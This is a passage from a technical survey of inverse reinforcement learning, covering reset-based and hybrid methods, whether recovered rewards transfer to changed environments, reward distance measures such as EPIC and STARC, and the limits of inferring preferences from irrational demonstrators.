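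MMDP produces a separate policy for every time step, which is impractical for long tasks. No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM) trains a single policy instead. It picks a random time step, starts the learner in a state the demonstrator visited at that time, takes a random action, and then follows the current policy to the end. Each round of NRMM has the same polynomial bound as a step of MMDP.

Both methods have the drawback that errors can grow with T². Suppose a mistake in the first state sends the learner over a cliff, where it loses 1 at every remaining step. If T = 100 and the learner makes this mistake 10% of the time, it loses about 10 per episode. But only one in a hundred training resets starts in the first state, so the average training error is 0.001. Multiplying this error by T² gives the loss of 10. Ordinary IRL starts every episode in the first state, so the full loss would show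 up in training immediately.

Behavioural cloning has the same worst case, but resets can still be better in practice because the learner sees the consequences of its own later mistakes. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three rows, where the goal is to stay in the top two and the demonstrator always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step moves down 10% of the time. Cloning copies the demonstrator's first action and stays in the middle row, so over 100 steps it loses 9.9 on average. MMDP tries the alternatives and finds that moving up first avoids this loss, because a later move down then only reaches the middle row.

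### FILTER

FILTER resets the learner to a demonstrated state with probability α and otherwise lets it start the episode normally. If the average error is ε from demonstrated states and ε′ from normal starts, the loss is at most the smaller of εT² and ε′T. Swamy and colleagues could not show how a given α affects the two errors, so they chose α by experiment.

They tested FILTER on five simulated tasks, including two versions of a large maze that a four-legged robot has to cross. Each learner received 25 demonstrations, and the results cover 10 random seeds. Cloning already matches the demonstrator with this much data, so on the locomotion tasks they sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one. FILTER found good policies faster than their IRL baseline, a much improved version of GAIL, on four of the five tasks. Resetting half the time worked best for locomotion, probably because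 the learner also has to build up speed before it can match the demonstrator's gait. Resetting every time worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder.

Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) report in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the strongest maze results also used the demonstrator's data in training, so these results don't show the effect of resets alone. When they ran FILTER on the large mazes without that data in training, the robot never reached the goal.

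FILTER also needs an environment that can start from any recorded state. Many simulators allow this, but a real robot can't be started in some states, such as the middle of a backflip.

### Demonstrations as training data

An easier way to use the demonstrations is to add them to the inner solver's training data. Solvers such as SAC keep a replay buffer of past transitions and train on random samples from it. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) takes half of each sample from the demonstrations, so the learner trains on high-reward states before it can reach them on its own.

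They also changed the target used to train the Q-values. SAC normally estimates the value of the next state s′ from an action ã that its own policy suggests, and a poor policy gives a low estimate. In demonstrated states, the demonstrator's next action a_E is also known, so Wu and Choudhury combine the two:

V(s′) = α · log[ exp(Q(s′, a_E)/α) + exp(Q(s′, ã)/α) ].

Here α is the weight on entropy. If one action is much better than the others, V is close to that action's Q-value, so the estimate no longer depends on whether the learner's policy has found a good action.

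The table shows how many iterations maximum entropy IRL needed to reach 70% of the demonstrator's score, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Original | Demonstrations in buffer | Buffer and Q-targets | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 | 18 times |
| Half-Cheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 | 2.13 times |
| Walker | 296 | 160 | 88 | 3.36 times |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 | 2.6 times |

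On Hopper and Half-Cheetah, most of the gain came from the new targets. Filling the buffer with only demonstrations made the results worse, because nothing then lowered the estimated value of states outside the demonstrations.

The new targets slightly change the inner problem. If both actions have the same Q-value, V exceeds it by α log 2, or 0.69 at the setting Wu and Choudhury used. SAC's ordinary entropy bonus, which applies elsewhere, is a different size. The solver may therefore favour demonstrated states for reasons unrelated to the candidate reward. The learner would then match the demonstrator, and the outer loop would stop adjusting the reward too early.

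Ren and colleagues' Hybrid Policy Emulation (HyPE) also trains the inner solver on a mixture of the learner's and the demonstrator's data. Its guarantee is that, after M inner iterations, the learner's loss relative to the demonstrator under the current candidate reward is at most of order T²/√M. M must therefore grow in proportion to T² to keep this bound at a fixed fraction of the largest possible loss. The guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the environment and the class of Q-functions.

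A second version, HyPER, learns a model of the environment from both kinds of data and resets the learner to demonstrated states inside the model, so the real environment never has to start in the middle of an episode. The guarantee has an additional error of order T² times the square root of the model's error, so an inaccurate model can weaken the guarantee substantially.

Ren and colleagues compared HyPE and HyPER with FILTER, IQ-Learn, cloning and the improved version of GAIL on Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker. Each learner had 64 demonstrations, and the environment again replaced some actions with random ones. HyPE and HyPER approached the demonstrator's score with fewer interactions than the others, and their advantage was larger on harder tasks. HyPER used 150,000 steps in the environment, while the methods without a model used a million. FILTER uses only the demonstrator's states,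 which may explain why it was slower than methods that also use the actions.

On the large mazes, HyPE made some progress but needed resets in the real simulator to beat cloning. HyPER beat cloning without those resets, and it matched cloning with about a tenth of the interactions that HyPE with resets needed. However, HyPER's model had been trained beforehand on a large set of recorded data. On the locomotion tasks with only five demonstrations, HyPE still learned fastest among the methods without a model. HyPER did poorly there, probably because its model was inaccurate.

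### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

Adding demonstrations to the buffer does not by itself stop unnecessary exploration. In the tree, a learner may assign a high value to the leftmost path and still try every other path in case one is better. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by using an offline reinforcement learning algorithm as the inner solver. Such algorithms learn from fixed recordings, so they assign low values to actions the data do not cover. If the data never contain "right", the learner gives going right a low value and does not try it.

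The HyIRL method still runs each new policy in the environment. It uses the results to update the reward and adds them to the data, so the policy can learn to recover from its own mistakes. The table gives the number of iterations needed to reach 90% of the demonstrator's score and stay there for five iterations. All the methods had demonstrations in the buffer, and the last four used pessimistic solvers.

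| Inner solver | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

The pessimistic solvers were faster in 14 of 16 cases, although the difference for AWAC on Hopper was within the margin of error. IQL's six iterations on Walker leave little time for the reward to influence the policy, so most of that result probably comes from staying close to the roughly 64 demonstrations. Other experiments are better evidence that HyIRL does more than copy the demonstrations. On a small maze, HyIRL with CQL reached 97% of the demonstrator's performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for SAC. On Half-Cheetah with occasional random actions, it reached 107%, compared with 78% for cloning.

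### Why competing with the demonstrator is enough

These methods do not always find the best policy for a candidate reward. Ren and colleagues prove that imitation doesn't require it. Write J(π, f) for the expected total that policy π collects under reward f. In round t of N, the method uses candidate f_t and policy π_t. The demonstrator's policy is π_E and the true reward is r. The theorem needs three assumptions:

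- The true reward is one of the allowed rewards.
- The reward updates have low regret, meaning that the candidates separate the demonstrator from the learner almost as well as the best single reward chosen in hindsight. Let R_f be the total shortfall, measured per time step.
- The learner competes with the demonstrator on average. Summed over all rounds, its total under each round's candidate falls short of the demonstrator's by at most R_π.

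The proof bounds the learner's average loss under the true reward:

average of [J(π_E, r) − J(π_t, r)]

≤ max over f of the average of [J(π_E, f) − J(π_t, f)]

≤ average of [J(π_E, f_t) − J(π_t, f_t)] + T · R_f/N

≤ R_π/N + T · R_f/N.

The first inequality holds because the maximum includes r. The second uses the low regret of the reward updates, and the third uses the learner's ability to compete with the demonstrator. Gradient descent on the reward keeps R_f on the order of √N, so the last term shrinks as 1/√N. An agent that picks one of the N policies at random for each episode then does almost as well as the demonstrator, apart from the inner solver's average shortfall R_π/N.

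The proof does not use the optimal policy for f_t, so it is enough for a solver to match the demonstrator under each candidate, even if a much better policy exists in some unexplored part of the environment. Swamy and colleagues had proved a similar result for nested methods that use resets. An earlier draft of their paper had wrongly concluded that such methods would not work. Their proof required the learner to compete with the demonstrator in every round. Ren and colleagues require this only on average, so their proof covers HyPER.

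### What happens to the reward

The same theorem removes the usual reason to expect a reward that explains the demonstrator's behavior. The demonstrator has to score higher than the learner's policies under each candidate reward, but it need not be optimal under any of them.

Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of four leaves. The demonstrator goes to the first leaf. Every candidate gives 1 to that leaf and an additional 1 to one of the other three. When the learner moves to the other rewarded leaf, the next candidate shifts that reward elsewhere, and the learner has to search again. Ren and colleagues say that the demonstrator is not optimal under any of these rewards. With their numbers, though, it ties for the best total, so it is optimal but not uniquely so. If the other leaf gives 2 instead of 1, their point holds:

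| Reward | Leaf 1 (demonstrator) | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 | Best leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Second candidate | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Third candidate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Average of the three | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

If the second candidate is in use and the learner searches from states on the demonstrator's path, it may miss leaf 3, which is in the other half of the tree, and settle on leaf 1. It then collects a reward of 1, as the demonstrator does, so no allowed reward can distinguish the learner from the demonstrator, and the updates stop. The learner imitates the demonstrator perfectly, but the reported reward is twice as high for leaf 3, which the demonstrator avoided, as for leaf 1. A new agent that explores the whole tree under this reward will go to leaf 3.

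Replay buffers and pessimistic solvers create the same risk. They keep the learner near the demonstrations even where the reward would not, and a new agent trained on the reward alone lacks that help. The experiments with these methods scored only the learned policies, so they do not test whether the reward works without it.

Training a new agent from scratch on a recovered reward directly tests whether the reward works. Sapora and colleagues did this with rewards recovered by modern deep methods, in the same environments where the demonstrations were made, and the new agents were consistently much weaker than the demonstrator. These methods updated the policy only a little between reward updates, so the result is not specific to demonstrated starting states. The cause is related, however, since neither approach fully solves the inner problem. Classical nested methods retrain a policy for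 every candidate reward, which gives some assurance that the final reward works. Sapora and colleagues improved retraining with few extra interactions by using an ensemble of reward networks, resetting the policy at random during training, and using a more stable loss.

### What would restore an explaining reward

One option is a final fit that starts from the reported reward. The learner solves the inner problem once without relying on the demonstrations and compares the best total with the demonstrator's. Under the second candidate in the four-leaf tree, the best total is 2 and the demonstrator's is 1, so the gap is 1. Ordinary nested updates can then continue until the gap is small. This requires global exploration again, but only for the last few candidates, and not at all if the transitions are known.

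Another option is to report an average of the candidates. In the table, the average explains the demonstrator even though no single candidate does. More generally, an average will explain the demonstrator if the reward updates have low regret, the allowed rewards include zero, and the learner competes on average with every policy instead of only with the demonstrator. Under the average reward, no policy then does much better than the learner did on average, and the reward updates ensure that the learner did not do much better than the demonstrator. The demonstrator is therefore close to optimal. This argument does not cover the methods above, because they save computation by not competing with every policy.

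A reward that passes this test could still be close to zero everywhere. Maximum entropy IRL largely rules this out by adding entropy to the learner's objective. At the equilibrium, the learner is soft-optimal for the reward and matches the demonstrator under every allowed reward. But reaching this equilibrium again requires a learner that can compete with all policies. An entropy bonus applied only in demonstrated states does not provide the same guarantee.

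### Learners that cannot copy the demonstrator

Ren and colleagues, like Swamy and colleagues, assume that the learner could in principle behave exactly as the demonstrator does. This assumption fails for a robot with shorter arms or poorer sensors than the demonstrator, which may be unable to reach some of the demonstrator's states or to continue from them as the demonstrator would. Training from those states can then waste time.

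This problem, known as misspecification, also affects cloning. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier result that cloning by maximum likelihood need not get worse with longer episodes if the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. For example, with a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the learner loses at most 18% of the largest possible total reward with at least 95% probability, whatever the length of the episode. The growth with T² that IRL papers often attribute to cloning is therefore not inevitable.

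The guarantee fails under misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the cloned and demonstrated behaviour can be larger than the best achievable by a factor proportional to T. Any method that sums a separate loss for each time step has this problem. The data contain enough information to avoid it, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a common cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove most of the growth for a standard class of linear models.

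*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar limit to IRL. Without assumptions about the policies available to the learner, the number of queries it needs can grow exponentially with T, even if it can query the demonstrator's Q-value for any state and action.

They therefore add an assumption about how flexible the learner is. At the demonstrator's states, they compare the improvement available from the best possible actions with the improvement that the learner's own policies can achieve. The largest difference, over all policies and allowed rewards, is the completeness error ε_Π. The learner may be unable to copy the demonstrator's actions and still have a small ε_Π if it has other actions that work almost as well. Their algorithm, GUITAR, resets the learner and works backwards much as MMDP does. After n rounds with an inner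 error of ε, its loss is at most

T · ε_Π + T² · ε + T · √(ln|F| / n).

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasise that the first term grows only linearly with T. But rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than T, and the bound is informative only if ε_Π is below 1 and ε is below 1/T. They acknowledge that the bound also does not account for whether a policy can recover from a mistake.

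The theory also suggests that it is better to start the learner from states its best available policy would visit than from everywhere the demonstrator went. Recordings of a similar robot can help, even if it performs worse than the demonstrator. How much they help depends on how well they cover the states that policy would visit. If the policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up only 1% of the recordings, the coverage penalty is at least 10.

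In one test, a barrier blocked the demonstrator's route through a maze, so the learner had to find a different one. Of the methods that learned by interacting, only GUITAR solved the task. FILTER, which kept resetting the learner to states on the demonstrator's route, failed. In another test, the learner's simulated body had different limb lengths and joint ranges, so resetting it to the demonstrator's states was impossible. GUITAR still learned faster than ordinary IRL. However, GUITAR's starting states in these tests came from the best policy the learner could follow, which would not be available in practice.

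The final reward is also harder to interpret when the learner cannot copy the demonstrator. The reward updates are based on differences between the two, and some differences will remain however well the learner performs. In the maze, a reward for states beyond the barrier would perfectly distinguish the demonstrator from the learner, even if the demonstrator only cared about reaching the exit. Pessimistic solvers may worsen this problem by keeping the learner on a route it cannot complete, a limitation that Wu and colleagues also mention.

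## Whether a recovered reward works in a changed environment

People often recover a reward to use it in a different environment, such as a robot with different limbs or a road network after a bridge has closed. A reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour may not work there, because two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the original environment can lead to different behaviour once the transitions change.

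### Swapping "go" and "stay"

Suppose we change the controls in the three-state example so that "stay" moves the agent one state to the right and "go" leaves it where it is. The demonstrator wanted to reach G, so a new agent should choose "stay" twice.

Suppose the recovered reward is the advantage, stored in a table indexed by state and action. The table gives 0 for "go" in either state, −0.09 for "stay" in A and −0.1 for "stay" in B. With the new controls, "go" keeps an agent in A. The agent never leaves A, because it receives 0 each time it chooses "go" and would receive −0.09 for "stay".

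The same numbers work if the table is indexed by transition, meaning the states where a step starts and ends. Staying in A then carries a penalty of 0.09 per step and moving to B carries none, whatever the actions are called, so the agent goes to G.

The original reward is just as sensitive to how it is stored. If it is stored as "1 for choosing 'go' in B", an agent that stays in B receives 1 per step.

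| Reward | Indexed by state and action | Indexed by transition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for entering G | Moves to B and stops there | Reaches G |
| Advantage | Never leaves A | Reaches G |

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes the ambiguity behind this, which is in how a reward is split between next states. Before the swap, "1 for choosing 'go' in B" and "1 for entering G" have the same average over next states for every action, so no demonstration could distinguish them. These averages depend on the transition probabilities, so they differ after the swap. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) contains no probabilities, so it is harmless in every environment with the same discount. But averaging it over next states makes the reward depend on the old probabilities.

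Shaping is therefore safe to carry over to a changed environment only when it is expressed as a function of the transition. Many shortcuts instead return a reward for each state and action. GenPQR, GLADIUS and IQ-Learn do this because their inverse Bellman step subtracts an average over next states. The final estimate of Cooke and colleagues also has this form.

The most extreme case is the reward log π, where π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. These probabilities sum to 1 in each state, so V = 0 solves the soft value equation under any transitions. A soft-optimal agent with this reward therefore copies the demonstrator's policy in every environment, including environments where those actions lead away from the goal.

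Methods that use shaping only inside the solver avoid the problem, because they discard the shaping afterwards. Methods whose reward depends only on the state also avoid it, if the true reward depends only on the state too. AIRL's recovery theorem covers such a case. The disabled ant test is consistent with this, since the state-only version of ML-IRL did far better than IQ-Learn.

### Demonstrations from more than one environment

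Demonstrations from a different environment can help identify the true reward when more demonstrations from the same environment cannot. Cao and colleagues consider two soft-optimal demonstrators who share a reward r(s, a) but differ in their discounts or transitions. The earlier formula gives the rewards that explain each policy, with a separate unknown V for each. Setting the two expressions equal gives |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward. Constant potentials can always do this, so the reward can be recovered at best up to an additive constant. Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators are enough to recover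 it up to a constant if only constant potentials produce the same new reward in both environments.

They did not check this condition in their experiments, and its original form is hard to check. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces it with a test that the matrix of the linear system has rank 2|S| − 1. In the three-state example, the environments before and after the swap pass this test, with rank 5. If only the discounts differ, the differences between the actions' transition matrices must together have rank |S| − 1. The example also meets this condition.

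Suppose the first demonstrator moves right with probability 0.8 in A and 0.9 in B, and the second moves right with the same probabilities using the swapped controls. Solving the equations with V(G) = 0 gives a reward of −2.01 for either action in A and −2.55 for either action in B. The recovered reward therefore penalizes every step before G, regardless of the action. AIRL's split gave the same numbers from one demonstrator, but only by assuming in advance that the reward does not depend on the action.

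These theorems assume that each action in each state has the same reward in both environments. A demonstrator who gets 1 for entering G violates this assumption, because the reward is for "go" before the swap and for "stay" after it. In the example, the equations still have a solution, which is −0.11 for either action in A and B. It differs from the true reward by more than a constant, but the difference is transition-based shaping with a potential of 1.11 on A and B, so an agent with this reward behaves correctly under both sets of controls. In larger environments, the equations may have no solution, which at least shows that the assumption fails.

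Some rewards stay ambiguous no matter how many demonstrators there are. If part of the state changes independently of the demonstrator's actions, like the weather or a market, the demonstrator's choices cannot show whether it prefers sunny days. *Identifiability and generalizability* proves that the reward is then never identifiable, even up to a constant. This is usually harmless because the new agent cannot influence the weather either. The paper therefore gives a weaker condition for transfer to one particular environment, which holds when another demonstrator in that environment would add no information about the reward.

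In a windy gridworld with 400 states, demonstrators under four different wind distributions were enough to meet the weaker condition, and the recovered reward gave the right policy for a new wind distribution. In a model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for full identification. The reward recovered from two demonstrators, with fluctuations of 0.02 and 0.04, still transferred to fluctuations of 0.6. When the reward was limited to three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the same two demonstrators were enough to identify it exactly.

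Observing behavior in two environments that differ only in discount can also be enough for the recovered reward to transfer to a third discount. A sufficient condition is that one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others, as the matrix for a reliable "stay" action always does.

### Environments that are too similar

The rank test gives only a yes-or-no answer, and passing it can tell us little when data are limited. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and a reward of 1 for being in the second. In one environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the other, one action in one state shifts the next-state probabilities by a small amount β. The pair passes the rank test for any β above zero. But both demonstrators act almost at random because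 their choices hardly matter, so the true reward with its sign reversed explains their behavior almost as well as the true reward does.

In a third environment, one action leaves the rewarded state and the other stays there. With a discount of 0.9, a soft-optimal agent leaves 34% of the time under the true reward and 64% under the reversed reward.

The three-state example shows how quickly small errors grow. Suppose the estimated probability that the second demonstrator remains in B is about 10% too high. The effect on the computed reward for choosing "go" in B depends on how the two environments differ:

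| Difference between the demonstrators | Error in the reward |
|---|---|
| Swapped controls | about 0.1 |
| Discounts of 0.9 and 0.8 | about 1 |
| Discounts of 0.9 and 0.89 | about 10 |

All three pairs pass the rank test, but Cao and colleagues had warned that the linear system must also be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data do not cause large errors in the solution.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank with principal angles, which measure how much the shaping terms of one environment differ in direction from those of another. The smallest angle is always zero, because constants belong to both sets. If the second-smallest angle is large enough, a reward under which both demonstrators are nearly optimal transfers with a small loss to any transitions. They also prove a single demonstrator is enough for small changes to the transitions. For a self-driving car,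 this might cover worn tyres but not a different city.

Their IRL algorithm takes on the order of K²/ε² steps to find a reward under which K demonstrators are all within ε of optimal, and it requires a reliable planner for every environment. Using several environments therefore multiplies the planning that most of the shortcuts are designed to avoid.

### Choosing which environments to observe

When demonstrations are hard to collect and environments are easy to alter, as in a driving simulator, the learner can choose the environment for each demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a two-phase method. The learner first cycles through a fixed list of environments until it has a usable estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much the demonstrator's behaviour in each environment would change if the reward varied in the ways that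 the data so far leave uncertain, and requests the next demonstration in the environment where the behaviour would change most.

For rewards that are linear in known features, the paper proves that the worst loss over the list then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. After the warm-up, the rate depends on how many dimensions of the reward the list can reveal, not on the list's length. In an environment outside the list, any part of the reward that no listed environment reveals adds a further loss, which more demonstrations do not reduce.

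The first experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrated trajectories from a list of 10 environments and was tested on 1,000 new environments. In one type of list, the environments were all about equally different from each other. In the other, some were near-duplicates and some were unlike the rest. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. "Environment design" is a method that Kleine Buening and colleagues published in 2024.

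| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With a single environment, IRL did worse than copying the policy, even though transfer is the usual argument for IRL. When the environments differed evenly, nearly all of the improvement came from observing several of them, and choosing them actively added little. When they differed unevenly, active choice accounted for more than half of the improvement. Skipping the warm-up gave the best results, so the theory seems too cautious on this point.

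In a second test, with 100 mazes of 49 cells, active choice without a warm-up needed 20 trajectories to match the result of taking the mazes in turn with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave the other cells open, a soft-optimal demonstrator wanders evenly among those cells, which shows that none of them has a reward of its own.

The method reduces the number of demonstrations needed but not the computation, because it still has to plan separately in each environment. Choosing the next environment reuses those plans, but designing one requires planning again for every candidate. The tests used simulated demonstrators that were exactly soft-optimal, with a known degree of randomness.

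### Choosing a reward without new environments

Often there is only one environment to learn from, so selecting a reward takes an assumption as well as data. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the true reward is simple. Among rewards that vary over time, it looks for either the one that changes least often or one that combines as few features as possible. Finding the reward that changes least often can be done exactly and quickly. Minimizing the number of features amounts to finding a low-rank matrix, which the paper approximates with a convex problem.

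The transfer test for the second approach used a 5 by 5 grid with a home cell and a water cell, whose rewards drifted over time. The method learned from the demonstrator's exact policy, then planned in a grid with extra walls and in one with sticky cells. The test measured how well the resulting policy predicted an agent that had the true reward. The method closed 94% of the gap between reusing the old policy and planning with the true reward in the grid with extra walls, and 73% in the grid with sticky cells. Maximum entropy IRL did worse than reusing the old policy in both grids, but it could fit only a reward that was constant over time. The test was also designed so that the true reward combined just two features, as the method assumes.

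Recovering such structure from recordings takes a lot of data. In a separate test on the same grid, where the rewards changed five times in 50 steps, the method needed 8 million trajectories to find all the changes. With 1 million, it found 3.5 on average.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, average the rewards that explain the demonstrations, without assuming anything about the reward's structure. Because these rewards can be arbitrarily large, they first bound the values and advantages in a way that gives every possible demonstrator policy equal weight. The average, or centroid, then has a simple formula. For an optimal demonstrator, it is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. In an unvisited state, it is one divided by the number of actions for every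 action. For a soft-optimal demonstrator with policy π, the centroid is log π, because the value function V ranges between bounds that are symmetric around zero and so averages out.

This takes almost no computation, but the result is again a table of states and actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a 10 by 10 grid where the new environment reversed the arrow actions, much like the swap of "go" and "stay". The new agent largely repeated the demonstrated actions and so moved in the opposite direction. That is correct if the demonstrator cared about the actions themselves, but wrong if it cared about where they led. Averaging cannot reveal which is true, because the choice to attach rewards to actions is made before averaging.

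Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use a more cautious rule. They choose the output whose largest possible loss, over all rewards that fit the data, is smallest. They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. A high value is a warning to collect more data before using the result.

One example concerns a person's preference between two ways of driving along a road with objects on it. The true difference in value between them was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, were consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The rule gives the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback did not establish which way of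 driving the person preferred.

The Rob-ReL algorithm compares two given policies. Using the same rule to plan in a new environment is harder to compute, and the resulting plan depends on how large the rewards are allowed to be. In the swapped example, suppose the reward is either 1 for entering G or the advantage attached to actions. An agent that moves to G loses nothing under the first reward and 0.18 under the second. An agent that remains in A loses 0.9 under the first and nothing under the second, so the rule favours moving. If the second reward is ten times larger, it explains the demonstrator's behaviour equally well, but moving could then lose 1.8, so the rule favours remaining in A.

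### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In simulations, where the true reward is known, researchers can compare the recovered reward with it directly. Correlation is the simplest measure, and Chen and colleagues used it for Loop-Free IRL. The next table compares three rewards with the original in the three-state example before the swap. The four possible steps from A and B have equal weight.

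| Reward | Correlation with the original | STARC distance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.58 | 0 | Reaches G |
| Original shaped with a potential of 10 on B | −0.79 | 0 | Reaches G |
| Original plus 0.2 for staying in B | 0.98 | 1.72 | Stops in B |

The correlation ranks the three rewards in the wrong order. The second reward is equivalent to the original, but its correlation is strongly negative. The third looks nearly identical to the original, but under it staying in B forever is worth 2 and entering G is worth 1.

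The distance in the third column removes shaping before it compares anything. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the first measure of this kind, EPIC. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where the average runs over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. If R contains a shaping term, the potentials in this expression cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The paper proves that, as the distance goes to zero, so does the loss from optimising one reward in place of the other.

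Because S and S′ are independent, EPIC also evaluates transitions that cannot happen, such as a jump from A straight to G. A learned reward can have any value there. A later measure called DARD draws next states from the environment's own transitions, but it has no such guarantee. Skalse and colleagues argue that neither measure tracks the loss closely enough, and propose a family of distances called STARC. One member of the family replaces each reward with

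E[ R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s) ],

where S′ follows the real transitions and V is the value, under R, of some fixed policy. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures the ordinary distance, which runs from 0 to 2. The average removes differences between possible next states, and the V terms remove shaping. In the example, with "always stay" as the fixed policy, the formula turns every shaped version back into the original reward.

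Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and that a large distance means the loss is large for some pair of policies. Any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC has neither property under their definition of loss.

To measure whether a reward transfers, a STARC distance has to use the new environment's transitions. The advantage attached to actions is at distance 0 from the original reward before the swap and 1.87 after it (with the fixed policy that remains in place). EPIC does not depend on the transitions, so it gives the same distance for every environment, but it penalises errors on steps that may be impossible in all of them.

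### Retraining an agent

The most direct test is to train a new agent on the recovered reward and score the agent with the true reward. Skalse and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and cannot show whether a poor score comes from the reward or from the training. In Cooke and colleagues' gridworld, for example, DQN failed when trained on the maximum entropy reward, even though that reward had the correct optimal policy.

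The choice of test environment matters at least as much. In the original three-state example, an agent trained with each action's advantage as its reward reaches G and gets a perfect score. So does an agent trained on log π or on Lazzati and Metelli's centroid, both of which only restate the policy. Retraining in the demonstrator's own environment can therefore show that a reward explains the behaviour, but any reward that does will pass, even if it keeps the agent in A after the swap.

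A useful test changes the environment so that it distinguishes between the plausible rewards. Disabling two of the ant's legs does this to some extent because the old actions no longer produce the old movements, but adding a wall far from the demonstrated route would not. Before any training, the principal angles between the old and new transitions give a rough guide to whether a change is a useful test. If they are all close to zero, success in the new environment is weak evidence that the reward will transfer to other environments.

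## When the recovered reward reflects what the demonstrator wanted

A reward can explain the demonstrator's behaviour and transfer to new environments but still not reflect what the demonstrator wanted. Most of the methods discussed so far assume that the demonstrator pursues the reward well, apart from random mistakes. But people forget things, misjudge odds and put off unpleasant tasks, and many of these failings are systematic.

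If the aim is imitation, it hardly matters whether the recovered reward misstates the demonstrator's goal. It does matter if the aim is to learn someone's actual preferences, which is the case Skalse and Abate (2022) study in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. Many pairs produce the same behaviour. In the three-state example, each of these produces "go, go":

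| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the total reward | 1 for entering G |
| Minimises the total reward | −1 for entering G |
| Maximises the immediate reward only | 1 for "go", 0 for "stay" |
| Goes right whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |

Every reward fits every policy, because a planner that ignores its reward can produce any behaviour. Observing the person in more environments removes the ambiguity due to shaping, but not the ambiguity due to the unknown planner. For any policy a robot follows based on such data, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

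Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest pair does not help. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy, so describing the policy takes at most a few more lines than describing any pair that fits it. A few more lines then turn the policy into either of the last two pairs in the table, so those two are always close to the simplest. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes only a few lines, so the second pair is about as simple as the first. Counting running time as well as length does not change the result.

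The shortest program for the policy may well contain the true planner and the true reward. A learner that favours short programs could find both and still fail to identify which part is the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. They support the conjecture with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational, but they do not prove it. Even without the conjecture, the main problem remains, because a preference for simplicity cannot choose between equally simple pairs.

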